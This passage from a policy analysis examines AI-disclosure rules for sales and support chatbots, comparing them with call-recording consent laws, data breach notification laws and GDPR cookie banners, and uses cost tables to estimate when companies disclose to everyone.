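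Tannenbaum works for the company behind Javo. Everyone who saw the agent in the trial also saw its notice, so we can't tell how much the notice reduced sales. But if it had cut sales by 80 percent, then without the notice the same agent would have sold to about 56 percent of the people it chatted with, which is hard to believe. An 11 percent cut would imply a rate of about 12.7 percent without the notice, which is quite plausible. The trial may also have missed some of the notice's effect, because these figures include only people who sent at least one message, and visitors who dislike AI may have seen the notice and never started a chat.

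Javo used the same sentence on sites serving the United States, Britain, France, Spain and Portugal. The recording comparison predicts this, but the experiment's need for a uniform design may also explain it.

Other experiments with typed conversations suggest that labels change little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier research in which conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered shoppers toward sponsored products. Participants who saw a warning label were about as likely as those who didn't to keep their chosen product instead of taking $1 in cash. The label disclosed a commercial motive, which ought to put people off more than learning that they are talking to an AI.

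However, *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a Portuguese policy brief, reports that disclosure hurts AI sales agents and attributes this to a bias in favor of humans. It recommends disclosing before the conversation and softening the effect with emojis, humor and personalization.

A loss of $1 per notice is therefore most plausible for unsolicited voice calls, the setting of both field experiments that measured a loss. It is least plausible when a customer opens a typed chat to ask a question.

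### Finding the customer and detecting the bot

Omni, the hotel company, complained that it couldn't tell where a mobile caller was. A bank with an AI support agent often doesn't need to know where a customer is, because AB 1609 uses the address on the customer's account. If using addresses cut the bank's error rate for strict-state customers from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, it would misclassify 120 people instead of 6,000, and its expected liability would fall from $300,000 to $6,000.

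Online shops have a harder time learning where a customer lives because many visitors chat before they log in. A shop might learn that a customer lives in Maine only when she enters a delivery address, after she has relied on the chatbot's advice.

The fourth premise is also weaker for AI. Public officials enforce most of the disclosure rules, and customers may never discover a violation. A secret recording can come to light when the company uses the file in a dispute. An undisclosed bot may leave a transcript, but a customer who doesn't suspect they talked to a bot has no reason to ask for it.

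Some customers will notice an artificial voice. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reported in February that none of the speech systems it tested passed a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machines from people. But those judges were listening for a machine, so they may have noticed more than a customer who is focused on disputing a bill. Newer voices may also be more convincing. Older judges did worse than younger ones, so older customers may be the least likely to complain about a missing notice.

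Investigators can check for undisclosed AI more easily than for secret recording. They can phone a company and ask the agent whether it is human, but a test call won't reveal a silent recorder.

Companies also have less reason to hide their use of AI than some other facts about their products. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that developers may rationally ignore a duty to describe their training data, because the description could expose them to copyright claims that cost more than the penalty for not complying. Disclosing that a support agent is an AI usually doesn't create that risk.

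The next table changes the recording example in several ways. Damages stay at $5,000 per violation, and running two versions of the system is assumed to cost nothing extra.

| Situation | Extra cost of telling everyone | Liability avoided | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording notice at 4.2 cents | $37,000 | $300,000 | Tell everyone |
| AI notice that loses $1 | $880,000 | $300,000 | Tell only where required |
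| AI notice at 4.2 cents, 0.1% of strict-state customers misplaced | $37,000 | $6,000 | Tell only where required |
| AI notice at 4.2 cents, 0.1% chance of paying for a violation | $37,000 | $30,000 | Tell only where required |
| Free typed label, 0.1% misplaced and 0.1% chance of paying | $0 | $600 | Tell everyone |

Whether a company shows the notice to everyone depends mostly on what the notice costs. If a label is free, the company should show it to everyone, even if it knows nearly every user's address and is rarely penalized for violations. If the notice costs a few cents, good address records or weak enforcement can lead the company to stay silent wherever the law allows.

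### When the customer sends an AI too

Recording laws assume that a person will hear the announcement. An AI notice may not reach a person if the customer has sent her own AI agent to shop. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that when consumers describe their preferences and identity to such agents, sellers can infer from an agent's behavior how much the buyer would pay, even if the agent never states a figure.

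Suppose a customer's agent negotiates with a furniture shop's chatbot over a sofa. The chatbot can announce that it is an AI, but the customer won't learn this unless her agent tells her, and she may not care. She would probably care more that the shop was using the conversation to estimate the most she would pay. A rule meant to keep people from mistaking a machine for a person doesn't address that use of the conversation.

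### Data breach letters

Breach notification laws require companies to tell people when someone obtains their personal data without permission. California's took effect in 2003 and was still the only one when ChoicePoint, a data broker in Georgia, gave criminals access to the records of about 145,000 people. ChoicePoint first notified only the roughly 35,000 Californians among them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005).

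According to Schneier's *ChoicePoint*, the company said it wouldn't notify anyone else because the law didn't require it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Treating Personal Data Too Casually*, its marketing director gave a different reason, saying the company had been waiting for investigators to confirm that there were victims across the country. ChoicePoint agreed to tell everyone only after attorneys general from 19 states pressed it to.

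ChoicePoint's first response counts against the prediction that companies will tell everyone. The company could sort the victims by state, so it first notified only the people it had to. It notified the others after pressure from officials and the public, and the cost formula leaves out that pressure.

Other states then copied California. Twenty-two passed breach laws in 2005 alone, according to Roll Call's *What's a data breach?* (2015), and the last two, in Alabama and South Dakota, took effect in 2018, according to the National Law Review. Recording laws never converged like this, perhaps because ChoicePoint gave legislators an obvious grievance by telling Californians first when their own residents were also at risk of identity theft. By contrast, someone in Georgia whom a company records without warning usually never finds out.

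All fifty states require notice of data breaches, but the details differ. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) counts 20 states that set a deadline of 30 to 60 days, while the others use phrases like "without unreasonable delay." Twenty-four let individuals sue, and only nine cover paper records. About 30 breach laws excuse a company from notifying people if harm is unlikely, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A company can meet the shortest deadline everywhere, but after a minor breach it may have to notify customers in one state but not another.

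Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent. The Journalist's Resource reports that the reduction was clearest 6 to 12 months after a law took effect and that the researchers found no evidence that it grew over time. People may have taken more care at first and then stopped paying attention.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, studied the provisions of these laws separately. He compared identity theft reports in states that adopted a provision with reports in a weighted combination of other states that resembled them before adoption.

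| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Notice rules also cover encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Basic notice to consumers, or a right to sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Notice required even if the risk of harm is low | About 5% more |

The last result might mean that needless warnings make people ignore useful ones. But Kesari counted reports of theft, so the extra letters may instead have prompted people to report thefts they would otherwise have missed. If the first explanation is right, it is an argument against labeling AI systems that everyone already recognizes.

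Legislators also hoped that companies would protect data better for fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this with Home Depot, which lost 56 million card numbers to hackers in 2014. They compared 188 stores that had a rival Lowe's within three miles with 114 that didn't, reasoning that angry customers could switch only if they had an alternative nearby. They found no sign of a decline in sales. Their sales estimate can't rule out a fall of around 15 percent, but their data on store visits make a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely.

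An AI notice could lose sales even if news of Home Depot's breach did not. Home Depot's customers learned of the breach from the news and could still buy the same paint, while a customer who hears an AI notice learns something about the conversation in which she is deciding whether to buy.

### Cookie banners

European websites need visitors' consent before they use tracking cookies, and refusing must be as easy as accepting. For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026), Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues checked archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 countries. Among the 2,479 that had a banner throughout the period, the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.94 percent in September 2018 to 30.66 percent in September 2024. The archives missed many banners, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures. Six years after the GDPR began to apply, most of these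 banners apparently still gave visitors no simple way to refuse.

Countries differed widely under the same EU rules. In September 2024, about 61 percent of Danish cookie banners had a reject option, compared with 14 percent in Lithuania and Bulgaria. Dimova and colleagues found that compliance was higher in countries whose regulators had handled more cookie cases, and that it was even more strongly associated with published guidance. Other national differences could explain part of both patterns. Slovakia reached 43 percent with no recorded cases or national guidance, possibly because companies there followed what was happening elsewhere.

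Enforcement against large companies seems to have had a wide effect. At the end of 2021 the French regulator penalized Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. Many other French sites added reject buttons over the following months, and Google changed its banners across the EU.

*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) concludes that most websites comply quickly once a ruling condemns a particular design, but that dubious designs spread where there is no ruling. "Quickly" seems generous, given how few banners had a reject option almost three years after the French decision. But the second claim is convincing. In 2019, around half of banners had options already selected, so clicking through without changing anything counted as agreeing. After the EU's top court ruled against that design, ambiguous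 "close" buttons became popular.

Companies care so much about banner design partly because it affects what visitors do. Dimova and colleagues note that a banner's layout and options significantly influence people's choices, so a reject button can cost a website advertising revenue. An AI label doesn't ask the customer to choose anything. The option to reach a human is closer to a reject button, and a company could hide it behind several menus.

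The study offers some evidence that companies tell everyone. When the researchers visited 500 sites, they detected about 74 percent of the banners through a European connection and 65 percent through an American one. Most sites with a banner evidently showed it to Americans too. But these sites had national addresses such as ".fr" and get few American visitors, so they had little to lose by showing them a banner.

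### Which precedent fits which AI rule?

No single precedent fits all the AI rules.

| AI rule | Closest precedent | Main similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Maine and New Jersey: a notice on sales bots | All-party recording consent | One sentence is enough, and the company may not know the customer's state |
| Utah's basic rule: answer when asked | One-party recording consent | The company may stay silent unless the customer asks |
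| California's AB 1609 | Breach notification | The company knows the customer's address and can treat Californians differently |
| State companion chatbot laws | Breach notification | Many states have similar laws with different details, and some require reports to officials |
| Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Cookie banners | National authorities enforce a common text, with guidance on design |

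AI companion laws resemble data breach laws in that both spread quickly after publicized harm and require companies to do more than send a notice. If Kesari's results carry over, California's annual reports on suicide prevention might protect users more than the AI label does, because the reports let officials see what companies are doing.

Article 50 should be easier to comply with than the cookie rules, since a chatbot notice needs no reject button and probably costs less revenue. It also places the duty on the company that supplies the chatbot. Under the cookie rules, website owners had to get consent, and many bought banner software for this. Dimova and colleagues found that the software suppliers did little to improve compliance, because they let owners choose the settings. In 2024, 55 percent of banners from one popular supplier, Cookiebot, had a reject option, compared with 13 percent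 from another.
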